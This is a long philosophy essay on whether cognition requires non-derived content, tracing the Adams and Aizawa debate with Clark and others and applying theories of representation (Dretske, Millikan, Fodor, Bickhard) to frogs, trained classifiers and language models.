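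The content condition is less strict than it sounds. Adams and Aizawa say it is unclear how much of each cognitive process must involve non-derived content, and in their 2010 essay they clarify that the condition rules out only processes that involve none. For example, the brain might represent the thought that John loves Mary by using symbols for John, Mary and loving, along with bracket-like elements that have no content of their own. This process would still satisfy the condition. The content also does not have to belong to separate symbols. It could be spread across the whole state of a system, so that no part has content by itself. This matters for neural networks because their activity is often spread out in this way.

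Adams and Aizawa defend the content condition partly with evidence about how people understand sentences. Someone who hears "The horse raced past the barn" takes it to be a complete sentence, and has to reinterpret it if the next word is "fell". The listener's language system seems to have formed a hypothesis about the sentence's structure. A hypothesis has content, and no convention assigns that content to the listener's brain state.

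Adams and Aizawa also use a regress argument against the idea that all content depends on interpretation. If Mike's thoughts have content only because Ike interprets him, something must give Ike's thoughts their content. This argument supports the claim that someone has non-derived content, but it does not show that every cognitive process must involve some. For that claim, they rely mostly on what they take to be a broad consensus among philosophers of cognitive science.

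The causal condition comes from the history of science. Francis Bacon, the seventeenth-century philosopher, listed hot things to find out what they had in common, and included sunlight, damp hay, horse dung and strong vinegar, which burns the skin. We now know that these things have no shared cause, and different sciences explain them. Adams and Aizawa expect behaviour that looks intelligent to have similarly varied causes. A computer program could hold a sensible conversation by looking up its replies in an enormous list of all possible conversations, but they deny that such a lookup would be a cognitive process.

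Adams and Aizawa say that Otto's notebook fails both conditions for cognition. The entry is in English, so its content is derived, while Inga's memory of the address has non-derived content. Otto also has to find the right page and read it, while Inga does not. Human memory shows regularities that notebooks lack. For example, people tend to remember the first and last items on a list better than the middle ones, but the middle entries in a notebook are as easy to read as the others.

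Adams and Aizawa accept that cognition could happen outside the brain. Some spiders inject their prey with enzymes and digest it before they eat it, so digestion can take place outside an animal's body. Cognition could have turned out the same way, but Adams and Aizawa think that in fact it has not. Their later paper *Andy Clark on intrinsic content and extended cognition* describes the possibility of extended cognition as a familiar idea, and the claim that it happens in many ordinary cases of tool use as the radical one. Clark replies that he and Chalmers claimed only that it would happen in circumstances that are fairly easy to imagine, not that it was so common, but the two sides still disagree about Otto.

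### The coupling-constitution fallacy

Adams and Aizawa also accuse Clark of the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to infer that an object is part of someone's cognitive processing merely because it interacts with that person in some important way. They joke that, on his view, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The same inference fails for a thermostat, where a metal strip expands as the room warms and so controls the heater, but the expansion takes place only in the strip. Nerve cells also make muscles contract without being part of the muscles.

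Clark agrees in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that the pencil doesn't think, but answers that a single neuron in a monkey's visual system doesn't either. He claims that the right sort of coupling makes an object part of a larger system that thinks. Zed Adams and Maher defend this reply in *Cognitive Spread*. They say the argument concludes that Otto and the notebook together form a cognitive system, not that the notebook is part of Otto. Besides the coupling, it relies on the premise that the notebook does the same job as something already recognised as part of a mind.

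This defence of the argument is fair, but we still need a mark of the cognitive. As Zed Adams and Maher point out, a bungee jumper and the cord form a tightly coupled system, yet nobody thinks that the jumper's thoughts spread into the cord. They agree with Adams and Aizawa that non-derived intentionality is the best way to tell such cases apart, but they think that Otto and his notebook jointly have it.

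### Clark's diagrams and Martian memories

Clark's main objection to the content condition is that people sometimes think with conventional images. In a Venn diagram, one circle might stand for birds and another for pets, and the area where they overlap stands for pet birds. These meanings are conventional, and therefore derived. Picturing the diagram to solve a problem is clearly a cognitive process, so Clark concludes that derived content can be part of cognition.

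Adams and Aizawa reply that Clark confuses the drawing with the mental image. Convention determines what overlapping circles mean on paper, but it does not follow that it also determines what the image means. The image might, for instance, get its content from its causal connections to other things. The invention of the diagrams is only a historical precondition for such images, just as the invention of the car is for images of cars.

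They add that people can only adopt a convention about something they can identify. A community can agree that a yellow flag will mean surrender because its members can point to yellow flags. Nobody can point to the brain states that carry thoughts in this way. We may know that Jones wants to go to a certain restaurant because she says so and looks up the address, but we don't know which state of her brain represents the restaurant.

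This is a good reason to think that brain states do not usually get their content by agreement, but it is less convincing for imagined diagrams. A person can decide "let this circle be the birds" without knowing anything about her neurons, because she can identify the circle as part of the image. Even if the circle's content is derived, her reasoning still satisfies the content condition so long as some of her other thoughts about birds have non-derived content. Clark's example therefore supports his more modest claim that a cognitive process can have parts whose content is derived, but it does not refute the condition.

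Clark needs only the modest claim to defend Otto. When Otto reads the address, the whole process includes brain states with non-derived content, so it satisfies the condition. Adams and Aizawa can exclude the notebook only by treating it separately, but a part of a system does not generally need every property that the whole must have. Clark points out that even if a cognitive system had to be capable of conscious awareness, its parts would not each have to be conscious.

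He also asks us to imagine Martians whose brains store pictures of printed pages that they can later recall and read. He thinks we would count these pictures as part of a Martian's memory even before the Martian reads them. But the words in the pictures have their meanings by convention, as the words in Otto's notebook do.

Clark's objection shows that the content condition cannot exclude the notebook on its own. The condition applies to processes but does not specify where one process ends and another begins. If the storage of the address is a different process from Otto's reading of it, something other than the content condition must explain why, and the obvious candidate is the causal condition.

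Clark rejects the causal condition too. He suspects that processes inside the brain differ from each other as much as they differ from the use of a notebook. For example, conscious seeing and using vision to guide a movement may involve different mechanisms. He says what matters is the role stored information plays in guiding behaviour. An experimenter might be able to change someone's memory of the colour of a car in an accident but could not change a notebook entry in the same way. Yet either record would guide the person's answer to a question about the car.

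Adams and Aizawa accept that the brain may contain several kinds of cognitive process, but they argue that the number is limited because genes and experience can shape nerve cells in only so many ways, while people can make tools from anything and design them to work on any principle. They doubt that a science could find interesting regularities covering everything from address books to pieces of string tied around a finger. Clark says no one can know this in advance. He is right that the question is empirical, but he does not identify a regularity that covers both Otto and Inga in the detail psychologists expect.

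### Menary's demand for a theory

Richard Menary objects that Adams and Aizawa have no account of what makes something a representation or of what determines its content. He compares this to doing genetics without a model of genes. Adams and Aizawa mention several theories of content, but when Menary criticised a causal theory of this kind, they said they were not committed to it.

*The Boundaries Still Stand* (Aizawa 2010) replies to a different critic, but its answer also applies to this objection. Aizawa says that he and Adams mention the theories only to show that many philosophers are trying to explain non-derived content. The two have published criticisms of some of these theories, and he says they endorse none because their argument doesn't need one.

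Whether the non-derived content criterion needs a theory of content depends on the case. Doctors could tell that smallpox was contagious long before anyone knew what a virus was, but the same methods left them unsure about other diseases. Similarly, we can know that English words get their meaning from English speakers without a theory of content. Aizawa's answer is therefore reasonable for what Otto has written, but it doesn't help with a state whose content, if it has any, has a disputed source.

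Menary argues that the distinction between derived and non-derived content makes no difference to cognition. Adams and Aizawa accept that a thought and a written sentence can have the same content, so he asks why only the thought should count as cognitive. He uses their own example of multiplying 347 by 957, which a person can do on paper or in her head by applying the same learned procedure to the same numerals.

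Menary's evidence that people think with conventional symbols comes from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene. According to Dehaene's model, humans inherit an approximate sense of quantity, and learning number words and numerals lets them calculate exactly. Menary argues that if cognitive content could never be derived, Dehaene's research would not be about cognition, which he considers absurd.

But the condition only requires cognitive processes to involve some non-derived content, and in Dehaene's model the inherited sense of quantity could supply it. Sameness of content doesn't show that origin is irrelevant either, because two things with the same content can still differ in origin, as a forged banknote can carry exactly the same words as a real one. Menary is right, however, to ask why origin should matter to cognition in particular. Adams and Aizawa assume this more than they argue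 for it.

Menary's most difficult example is the thought that π is the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter. He says that no existing theory explains how a brain state could get this content from natural relations alone. He thinks it more likely that the thought inherits its content from public language. If he is right, much human thought has derived content, and the content condition holds only because such thought also depends on simpler states with non-derived content.

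### Fisher's objection that the condition asks too much

Justin Fisher reviewed Adams and Aizawa's book, also called *The Bounds of Cognition*, in 2008, the year it was published. According to the book, cognition must involve representations whose meaning does not depend on any other capacity to represent things. Fisher argues that much of human cognition fails this test, because the content of long-term memories depends on that of perceptions and short-term memories, and the content of imagination depends on that of earlier perceptions.

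Aizawa replies that "derived" has more than one sense. He imagines a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. People adopt the convention that a row of n strokes stands for the number n, and program the machine to compute S(x) = x + 1. Given four strokes, it adds one more. The machine has derived the symbol for five from the symbol for four, but the five strokes mean five because of the convention, not the calculation. So a memory can be derived from a perception without getting its content by convention, since one part of the brain doesn't set up conventions for another.

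Aizawa is less sure about another of Fisher's examples, and admits that it needs more work. Some perceptual states represent relations, such as one thing being on top of another, and a system may be able to represent this relation only if it can already represent the related things. This is a problem for the wording in the book, which requires independence from all other representation, but not for the strict sense of "derived", because one state can depend on others in the same system without anyone assigning it a meaning.

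Fisher also complains that Adams and Aizawa never ask whether a notebook could satisfy one of the theories of non-derived content they mention. Aizawa replies that they do ask this. He says that objects outside the head could have non-derived content and that each case has to be considered separately. But he thinks a theory that gave non-derived content to ordinary notebook entries would almost refute itself, because these entries are standard examples of derived content.

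Zed Adams and Maher, by contrast, want an account of original intentionality that does not assume either that the notebook has it or that it lacks it. Their demand is reasonable because an object can have content from more than one source. Nobody disputes that the words in Otto's notebook have the meanings that English gives them. But this does not rule out Clark's suggestion that the entries might also have acquired non-derived content through their role in guiding Otto.

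Fisher's last example is an alien, whom Aizawa calls Marty the Martian. Marty remembers things by writing them down with a tiny pencil inside his head. Fisher thinks this is plainly a cognitive process, even though it works very differently from human memory. Aizawa stands by his theory and denies that the process is cognitive. He says Marty shows how someone might find the museum without really thinking about it.

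Aizawa's position is consistent, but it is less suited to deciding whether an unfamiliar system thinks. He and Adams want to show that psychologists are justified in studying processes that occur in brains and not in notebooks, and he does not much mind whether other people use the word "cognitive" more broadly. Human memory is a reasonable standard for that purpose, but an unfamiliar system may fail to meet it only because it is unfamiliar. The content condition is more useful for judging such systems because it does not require them to work as humans do.

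### A file, a variable and an activation pattern

The content condition does not exclude machines as such. Adams and Aizawa imagine a future in which scientists have discovered the program of the human mind and run it on a computer. They say the computer would not be cognitive unless its states met the conditions for having non-derived content. They therefore agree with Searle that running the right program is not enough for cognition, but their 2008 book explicitly allows that a machine's states could have non-derived content.

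Three examples from computing show how the condition applies. The first is a file in which an AI assistant has saved the note "The user's office is on 53rd Street" for use in a later conversation. The second is a variable that a programmer has named "temperature" in a program that controls a heating system. The third is a pattern of activations that a neural network developed during training. Suppose that this pattern occurs when the cat in a story is outdoors, and that interventions on the activations have shown that the network uses the pattern to continue the story.

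| Item | What seems to give it content | Is the content derived? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's file | The conventions of English | Yes |
| The variable "temperature" | The programmer's choice of name and purpose | Yes |
| The activation pattern | No convention or assignment, so either something else or nothing | Apparently not, but it may have no content |

The file is the closest equivalent of Otto's notebook, because it too is in English. The assistant wrote the note itself, but this makes no difference, just as it makes no difference that Aizawa's Turing machine wrote the fifth stroke. Reading the note will affect the network's activations, but whether those activations have non-derived content is a separate question from what the words in the file mean. Clark could still argue that the file is part of a larger cognitive system, as long as something else in the system has non-derived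 content.

The file's content is derived because the file uses a public language, not because it is outside the network. If the assistant saved a list of its own activations instead of a sentence, no convention of English would give those numbers a meaning. Whether they had content would depend on whether the original activations did.

The variable's name helps people read the program but doesn't determine what the variable does. If the programmer changed "temperature" to "x7" throughout, the program would control the heating exactly as before. In the software that runs language models, a setting called "temperature" usually controls how random the output is.

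The value of the variable is a harder case than its name. If a thermometer supplies the value, the value has a causal connection to the room, whatever the programmer calls the variable. But, as with a fuel gauge, a wrong value counts as an error because of what the designer meant it to record. The content therefore still looks derived, although someone who thinks even a purpose supplied by a designer can fix non-derived content might disagree.

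Nobody chose a meaning for the activation pattern. For a simple image classifier, by contrast, programmers keep a list that pairs each output unit with a label, and if they swapped the labels "cat" and "dog", users would interpret the same output differently. Programmers normally have no such list for the patterns inside the network. The engineers chose the training task and people wrote the stories, but those facts too are historical preconditions, not conventions about what the pattern means.

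Their argument about access needs some adjustment for a network. Nobody can yet pick out the brain state that carries a given thought, but researchers with full access to a network can record its every activation. They could agree that a certain pattern will mean "Tuesday". The pattern would then have a derived content for them, but nothing in the network would change, and it would continue the story as before. The fact that people could adopt such a convention does not show that a convention determines what the pattern already means, if it means anything.

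Nobody assigned a content to the pattern, but this does not show that it has non-derived content, because it might have no content at all. Nobody assigned a content to the cracks in a rock, and most people think they have none. Unlike the cracks, the pattern correlates with something in the stories and affects what the network does next. Philosophers disagree about whether this is enough for the pattern to have content. Searle would say that it is not. On theories that tie content to function, the pattern might have the content that the cat is outdoors if training kept the pattern because it tracked the cat. Egan would call this description a useful gloss.

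The content condition therefore gives researchers a definite question about each item, which is whether an interpreter, a user or a convention determines its content. The answer is fairly clear for the file and the variable. For the activation pattern, ruling out these sources is only the first step, and Menary's objection then applies in full. Two people who agree about how the pattern arose, what causes it and what it does could still disagree about which of these facts determine its content, and therefore about whether it satisfies the condition.

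Even if the pattern did satisfy the condition, this would not show that the network thinks. Adams and Aizawa offer the condition as a necessary one, and they would also ask whether the network's processes belong to the right causal kind. In 2001 they denied that the chess programs of the time played by a cognitive process, because those programs examined millions or billions of moves while grandmasters seem to consider very few. Someone who finds that standard too closely tied to human beings needs another account of what a system must do with its content, such as the possible-futures requirement.

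## The frog's fly detector: content from function and history

Adams and Aizawa require non-derived content for cognition but do not endorse any theory of where it comes from. Philosophers who do propose theories often test them on the example of a frog catching flies. A frog flicks out its tongue and swallows a passing fly, and it does the same with a small dark pellet tossed past it. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that some fibres in the frog's optic nerve respond strongly to small, dark, moving objects and much less to large or stationary ones. A fly and a pellet therefore produce much the same activity in the nerve, which triggers the same flick of the tongue.

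Nobody interprets this activity, the frog's signal, or has assigned it a meaning, so any content it has is non-derived. On the natural reading, the signal means "fly" and the pellet has fooled the frog. If it instead means "small dark moving thing", it is correct about the pellet, even though the frog gets no meal. Some philosophers, notably William Ramsey, doubt that a mere relay between eye and tongue represents anything. Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Jerry Fodor offer theories on which it can, but they disagree about what it represents.

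### Dretske and the function of indicating

Dretske starts with a relation he calls indication. A state R indicates a condition C when, given suitable background conditions, P(C | R) = 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his doorbell example. In a neighbourhood where only visitors press doorbells, a ringing bell indicates that someone is at the door. If people start making the buttons out of nuts and squirrels start pressing them, a ringing bell no longer indicates a visitor.

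If R occurs and indicates C, then C is the case, so indication can't be mistaken. Dretske therefore adds the idea of a function. Roughly, R represents C if evolution or learning gave R control over some movement because R indicated C. Just as a failing heart still has the function of pumping blood, a state could have the function of indicating flies even when there is no fly.

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, explains how Dretske distinguishes two causes of behaviour. The triggering cause of a frog's snap is whatever sets it off on a given occasion, which may be a pellet. The structuring cause is whatever explains why the signal came to control the tongue, and Dretske uses it to fix the signal's content.

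Buckner then raises a dilemma about how strict indication has to be. If indication requires a probability of one, the frog's signal never indicated flies, since the frog's ancestors presumably snapped at the occasional drifting seed. At best it indicated small dark moving things, so responding to a pellet is not an error. Errors could occur only after the frog left the conditions in which the signal acquired its function. Buckner thinks this is unrealistic because animals make mistakes while they are learning. If a weaker correlation is enough, mistakes are easy to explain, but the signal was correlated with flies, food and small dark moving things, so Dretske needs some other way to choose among them.

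Dretske recognised a version of this problem in certain ocean bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that guide them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can survive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. One could say that the magnets misrepresent where the sediment is, or that they correctly represent the local magnetic field.

In 1986 Dretske responded that determinate content requires learning. If an animal can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, there is no fixed list of signs that its internal state could represent instead of the thing itself. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops when the animal dies, so the list is eventually complete. The requirement also seems to deny content to inborn perception, presumably including the frog's signal. Dretske later dropped learning as a condition for content, but still required it for the kind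 of content that explains behaviour.

### Millikan and what the consumer needed

Millikan explains a signal's content by looking at its consumer, the system that uses the signal to do some job of its own. The content is, roughly, the condition that had to hold for the signal to help the consumer succeed in the past. For example, a beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Diving helped beavers in the past because danger was near, so the splash means danger, even if most splashes are false alarms.

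The consumer of the frog's signal is the machinery that aims the tongue and swallows what it catches. This machinery helped past frogs survive only when what it caught was nourishing. The signal therefore means something like "food here", and it is wrong when a lead pellet triggers it, no matter how often the frog swallows one. It would also be wrong if a poisonous fly triggered it, but not if a pellet of minced fly did.

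Millikan also denies that any individual's visual system can have the function of producing reliable correlations. A correlation between red things and "red" states across people depends on everyone's visual systems, and one person's visual system cannot have the function of making other people's visual systems work properly. She regards the correlation as a side effect of many visual systems each performing their own functions.

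Critics of Millikan's theory often object that a frog cannot tell food from lead, so taking its signal to mean "food" attributes more to the signal than the frog's eyes can detect. Karen Neander also ties content to function, but she prefers contents closer to the features that the visual system has the function of responding to. On her view, the signal means something like "small dark moving thing".

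### Fodor and asymmetric dependence

Fodor wants a theory that does not depend on history at all. He accepts that many things besides cats can cause a thought of a cat, and looks for a difference between the causal connections. Roughly, a state R means C if three things are true:

1. Cs cause Rs.
2. Some things that are not Cs also cause Rs.
3. The other things cause Rs only because Cs do, but Cs would cause Rs even if the other things did not.

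Fodor calls the third condition asymmetric dependence. Joan took a small fox for a cat. Foxes can cause her cat-thoughts only because cats do and foxes sometimes look like cats. If cats stopped causing these thoughts, foxes would stop too. But if Joan learned to recognise foxes, cats would still cause cat-thoughts. Her thought is therefore about a cat, and applying it to the fox is an error.

On Fodor's theory, the frog's signal means "small dark moving thing", because flies set it off only by being small, dark and moving. If small dark moving things no longer set it off, flies wouldn't either. But if flies evolved to be large and white, other small dark moving things would still set it off. The signal is therefore not in error when a moving pellet sets it off. An error would require some other cause, such as an electrode that stimulates the nerve when nothing is moving.

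This theory explains error without appealing to the past, but it is less clear why one connection should depend on another. The Stanford Encyclopedia also notes that Fodor's laws apply to an "intact" perceiver, presumably one whose senses work properly. If working properly means doing what evolution selected the senses to do, the theory still depends on history.

### Fly, food or small dark moving thing?

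Fodor also uses the frog to attack Dretske's and Millikan's approach. In the ponds where frogs evolved, most small dark moving things were flies, and flies were food. A frog that snapped at flies and a frog that snapped at small dark moving things would have eaten the same things and left the same number of descendants. Fodor concludes that natural selection cannot determine which of these the signal has the function of detecting.

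Dretske and Millikan can reply that selection depends on which properties made a difference, not only on which ones occurred together. If flies had been just as dark but had no nutritional value, the detector would not have spread. But it also would not have spread if flies had been just as nourishing but invisible to frogs. Darkness and nourishment both help explain why the detector spread because they are at different points in the same causal chain. Neander locates the detector's content near the start of that chain, and Millikan locates it near the end.

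The frog's sensitivity to darkness explains why it snaps at pellets, while its need for food explains why it has the detector at all. There is a reason for each choice of content, but it is hard to see why either should be the only correct one. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports an apparent consensus that no proposed solution is convincing, though it considers Millikan's one of the two best. The signal's content may simply be imprecise, like that of the machinery that detects symmetry. It would then exclude "large white stationary thing" but would not settle whether the signal means "food" or "fly".

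### Swampman and the missing past

Even if history could settle the content, some systems might lack the right history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes the best-known example, from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact physical copy of a person. This "swampman" would walk, talk and answer questions as the original would. But evolution did not shape his brain, and he has never learned anything. On a theory that derives all content from history, none of his states mean anything.

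The same could happen to a frog. A swamp frog would snap at flies and live as long as any other frog, but on Millikan's theory its signal would not mean "food". On Fodor's theory the signal would have the same content as in an ordinary frog, because the causal connections are the same.

One reply is that our intuitions about swampman are a poor guide. Supporters of function-based accounts usually want to discover what representation is, as chemists discovered what water is. Being able to recognise water in a glass doesn't make us experts on its nature. Just as a substance might look like water without being water, a creature might act like a thinker without having contentful thoughts. This position is consistent, but many people find it hard to believe that swampman's first words are meaningless.

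Nicholas Shea, whose function-based account is more flexible, accepts that swampman's states have no settled content at first. But he thinks they can acquire it once swampman interacts with his surroundings and learns from feedback. Landau and Keren think this is a useful answer for artificial systems, which did not evolve but may acquire functions through learning or design.

A copy of a trained network has its weights because training produced them in the original, much as a frog has its genes because they helped its ancestors, so the copy is not a swampman. The equivalent of a swampman would be a network whose weights came from a random number generator and happened to match those of a trained network. It would behave identically to the trained network but have no history of training.

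### Can training confer a function?

Suppose engineers want a program that tells wolves from dogs. They collect and label equal numbers of wolf and dog photographs, but by accident every wolf photograph contains snow and no dog photograph does. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs with this flaw to study whether people would trust it.

A simplified version of the network shows what training does. Its snow unit, s, is +1 if there is snow in the photograph and −1 if there is not. Its outline unit, a, is +1 if the animal's outline looks like a wolf's and −1 if it does not. The outline unit is right 70 per cent of the time. The network calculates the probability of a wolf as p = σ(wₛs + wₐa), where wₛ and wₐ are the weights on the two units and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

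Both weights start at zero, so p is 0.5 for every photograph. Training then uses gradient descent, which repeats the following steps:

1. The training program compares p with the label y, which is 1 for a wolf and 0 for a dog.
2. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. With a standard measure of error, this is (p − y) times the value of the unit.
3. It averages the results over all the photographs and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

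The snow unit matches the label every time, so its weight grows faster. With a step size of 1, the first round raises the snow weight to 0.5 and the outline weight to 0.2. The snow weight then keeps growing, while the outline weight settles at about 0.4. When the snow weight reaches 5, the network gives a husky in the snow a 99 per cent probability of being a wolf, even if its outline looks like a dog's.

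The snow unit has a large weight because relying on it reduced the error, much as natural selection preserved the frog's detector because relying on it brought in food. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed that X has the function Z if X is there because it does Z and Z results from X's being there. The snow unit seems to fit this analysis, and no engineer decided that the network should rely on snow.

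Natural selection works on a population of variants that reproduce at different rates, but gradient descent usually works on a single network, and the training program calculates how a slightly different version would have performed. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a proposal by Justin Garson to count a process as selection if it retains some things rather than others, even if nothing reproduces. His proposal could cover connections in the brain, but it may not cover gradient descent, which adjusts every weight instead of keeping some and discarding the rest.

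Fitting Wright's explanatory pattern is not enough to give something a function, because his original formula counts too many effects as functions. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go, the current flows through him because he is gripping the pole, and he is gripping it because the current flows. Yet nobody would say that the function of his grip is to let the current through. Wright later added that the effect must be beneficial in some way. Food benefits a frog regardless of anyone's opinion, whereas a lower error benefits a classifier only by a standard that the engineers chose.

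The engineers' role is the most serious difficulty. A function that depends on someone's purposes cannot explain non-derived content. Wojciech Kryszak makes a similar objection in a comment on a blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière. Engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until they perform well, and he asks why training a network should differ when people judge the success of both.

Selective breeding suggests that a system's states need not get their contents directly from the purposes of the people who shaped it. A breeder who wants dogs that find truffles can pick the most successful dogs in each generation without knowing anything about their brains. The breeder never assigns a meaning to the state that lets a dog recognise the smell, and engineers likewise assign none to a network's internal states. But the purposes of breeders and engineers still help to explain what counts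 as success.

If training confers functions, they may not be permanent. On some theories, a trait's function depends on recent selection, so an emu's small wings no longer have the function of flight. Further training on a new task could likewise change what a network's internal states are for.

It also remains to be decided which function the snow unit has. The output "wolf" is wrong about the husky in any case, because engineers and users give that word its meaning. The three theories give different answers about the unit itself:

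| Theory | What the snow unit means | Is it in error about a husky in the snow? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske, with strict indication | Snow or a wolf, since the unit indicated both in the training photographs | Unclear |
| Millikan | A wolf, since relying on the unit succeeded only when there was a wolf | Yes |
| Fodor | Snow, since wolves set the unit off only when there is snow | No |

The answer for Millikan needs a qualification, because the unit's function might be to predict labels. The training program compared the network's output with labels and had no access to wolves, so success required only that someone had labelled the photograph "wolf". If an engineer had labelled a dog as a wolf, training would have moved the weights towards that label.

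### The vector grounding problem

Language models seem to have even less contact with the world, because many of them learn only from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how the vectors in such a model could refer to anything beyond language, unless human readers supply the reference. They call this the vector grounding problem, after the symbol grounding problem that Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more Chinese words, never to the things they stand for.

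A thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrates the same worry. Two English speakers on neighbouring islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers them itself. It has never seen a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to the people who read them. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt this, because language models often give plausible answers to such questions, but they think the problem would remain even if nobody ever noticed the difference.

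They argue that people use the word "grounding" for five different relations:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing in the world that it is about.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word or concept to representations involved in perception and movement.
- Relational grounding connects a word to other words, through inferences or patterns of use.
- Communicative grounding is the process by which speakers make sure they understand each other.
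- Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of information, as when the medical program MYCIN searched its rules about blood infections.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that only referential grounding can solve the problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect representations only to more representations. Sensorimotor grounding, Harnad's own solution, might connect the word "cat" to a mental image, but this helps only if the image is already about cats. Relational grounding isn't enough because many different networks of words could be equally coherent, and something else has to connect one of them to the world.

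Coelho Mollo and Millière propose two conditions for referential grounding, taken from function-based accounts. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and a process of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. In the version of their paper published in February 2026, they argue that language models can meet both conditions without cameras or bodies.

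A language model could meet the information condition because people who experience the world wrote its training text. What they write about rain depends partly on when and where it rains. The connection is indirect, but people also learn about quarks and ancient cities through books and instruments. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a language model differs substantially from the biological case because it depends entirely on other people's reports.

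They suggest two ways for a model to meet the selection condition. The more straightforward is fine-tuning, further training that favours answers with certain qualities, such as being helpful or true. If a state persists because it helps the model give true answers, the state's success depends on what the world is like. They suggest more tentatively that learning to predict text may be enough in limited domains. For example, a model that predicts legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the board because they help it predict the next move.

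Coelho Mollo and Millière use another thought experiment to argue that cameras and bodies are not essential. Imagine that millions of people have brain implants that record everything they see, hear and do, and that engineers train a network to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would connect words to sights and movements in great detail. But, like a language model, it would learn by predicting recorded data, and its access to the world would be no more direct. Content depends on whether training favoured states because they carried information that helped the system act successfully, so a network connected to a robot does not gain content merely because the robot moves around. They think that recent robot models may meet this condition, because their training links perception and action to success.

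The argument about fine-tuning faces the same problem as the wolf labels. When people rate a model's answers, they reward answers that seem true to them. A state that tracked the raters' beliefs would earn the same reward as one that tracked the facts when the raters were right, and more when they were wrong. The argument is stronger when success does not depend on anyone's opinion, for example when a computer program has to run correctly. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

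*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence that a model understands language. One answer is that it would settle whether the model's states have the non-derived content that Adams and Aizawa require. Even if they do, that content might not match human concepts. Coelho Mollo and Millière think models might track features of the world for which people have no words.

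### Bickhard's demand that the system detect its own errors

On Millikan's theory, a biologist could work out that the frog is wrong about the pellet by studying how frogs evolved. The frog cannot do this and may never discover its mistake. The philosopher and psychologist Mark Bickhard argues that error of this kind exists only from an observer's point of view. On his account, a system has representations only if it can detect, at least sometimes, that they are false.

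Bickhard suggests that a system can detect its own errors by anticipating how its interactions will go, since it cannot step outside its own states to compare them with the world. The frog's signal might prepare it to flick its tongue and then swallow something that feels and tastes like prey. If the result is different, the failure is an event inside the frog that can change what it does next. A frog that swallowed pellets all day without changing its behaviour would not meet Bickhard's requirement, but one that spat out a pellet and became slower to snap at similar objects would come much closer.

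Buckner uses a similar idea to address indeterminacy. He proposes that a representation is about whatever it tends to track better over time as the system corrects its mistaken predictions. If a frog's corrections gradually made its signal respond more to food and less to other dark specks, the signal would mean "food" even while other specks still triggered it. This gives a reason to prefer "food" to "small dark moving thing". It may not separate "food" from "fly" in a pond where flies are the only food, since the same corrections would improve tracking of both. Buckner also allows that simpler kinds of content could come from evolution or basic conditioning, so his theory does not rule out content in a frog that never learns.

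Once its weights are fixed, the wolf classifier fails Bickhard's requirement for the reason Bielecka and Miłkowski gave about networks that stop changing after training. During training, the training program detects errors, but it relies on labels that people supplied. Even if we count that program as part of the system, it detects only that an output doesn't match a label.

Suppose instead that engineers put the classifier in a patrol robot. When the robot classifies an animal as a wolf, it predicts that the animal will keep its distance. Huskies in the snow keep running up to it, so its predictions fail, and it gradually relies less on snow. The robot detects these errors through the consequences of its own classifications, and the errors change the states that caused them. A language model that writes a program, runs it and corrects it after an error message does something similar. But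 if its weights stay fixed, the correction lasts only while the model has access to a record of what happened.

Bickhard's requirement that a system be able to detect its own errors would be too strict if it applied to every error, because people have false beliefs that they will never discover, and these beliefs still have content. Bickhard can answer that he requires only a general capacity to detect error. A system's error detector could also be wrong. If it had to represent a mismatch in order to detect it, that representation would need its own error detector, and so on. Bickhard avoids this regress by treating the failure of an anticipated interaction as a physical event that changes what the system does, whether or not anything represents it as a failure.

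### Do these theories presuppose representation?

Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that this kind of regress is much more widespread and affects the main theories of mind. Wu asks how a physical system that represents nothing could come to have its first representation, and claims that each theory, when applied to this question, relies at some point on a system that already represents things.

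In Wu's demanding sense, a representation must be directed at something, later processes must be sensitive to what it is about, and the system itself must be able to register when it is wrong. Smoke carries information about fire but does not represent fire in this sense, and Wu thinks a network can likewise encode statistical patterns in its data without representing anything.

Wu thinks that function-based accounts are circular if someone uses them to explain the first representations, just as it would be circular to explain how the first replicating molecule arose by appealing to genetic replication. Wu does not object to these accounts leaving something unexplained, as every theory does. Early geneticists, for example, could use genes to explain inheritance without knowing what genes were made of.

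Wu grants that natural selection does not presuppose content, but objects to Millikan's appeal to a consumer. For Millikan, a state can have content only if another part of the organism, the consumer, uses it to guide behaviour. Wu argues that a system organised in this way already uses states as representations. Explaining this organisation by an earlier one raises the same question about the earlier one.

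One can test the charge by describing how the frog's signal might have evolved. Imagine an ancestor of the frog that has no representations. One of its cells happens to fire when small dark things move past, and a mutation connects that cell to a muscle that moves the tongue. Animals with this connection catch more food and leave more descendants, so the connection spreads. The signal now has a consumer and a history of selection, which is roughly what Millikan's theory requires. This history involves only cells, muscles, food and descendants. The tongue "used" the signal only in the sense that the signal moved the tongue, which helped the animal eat.

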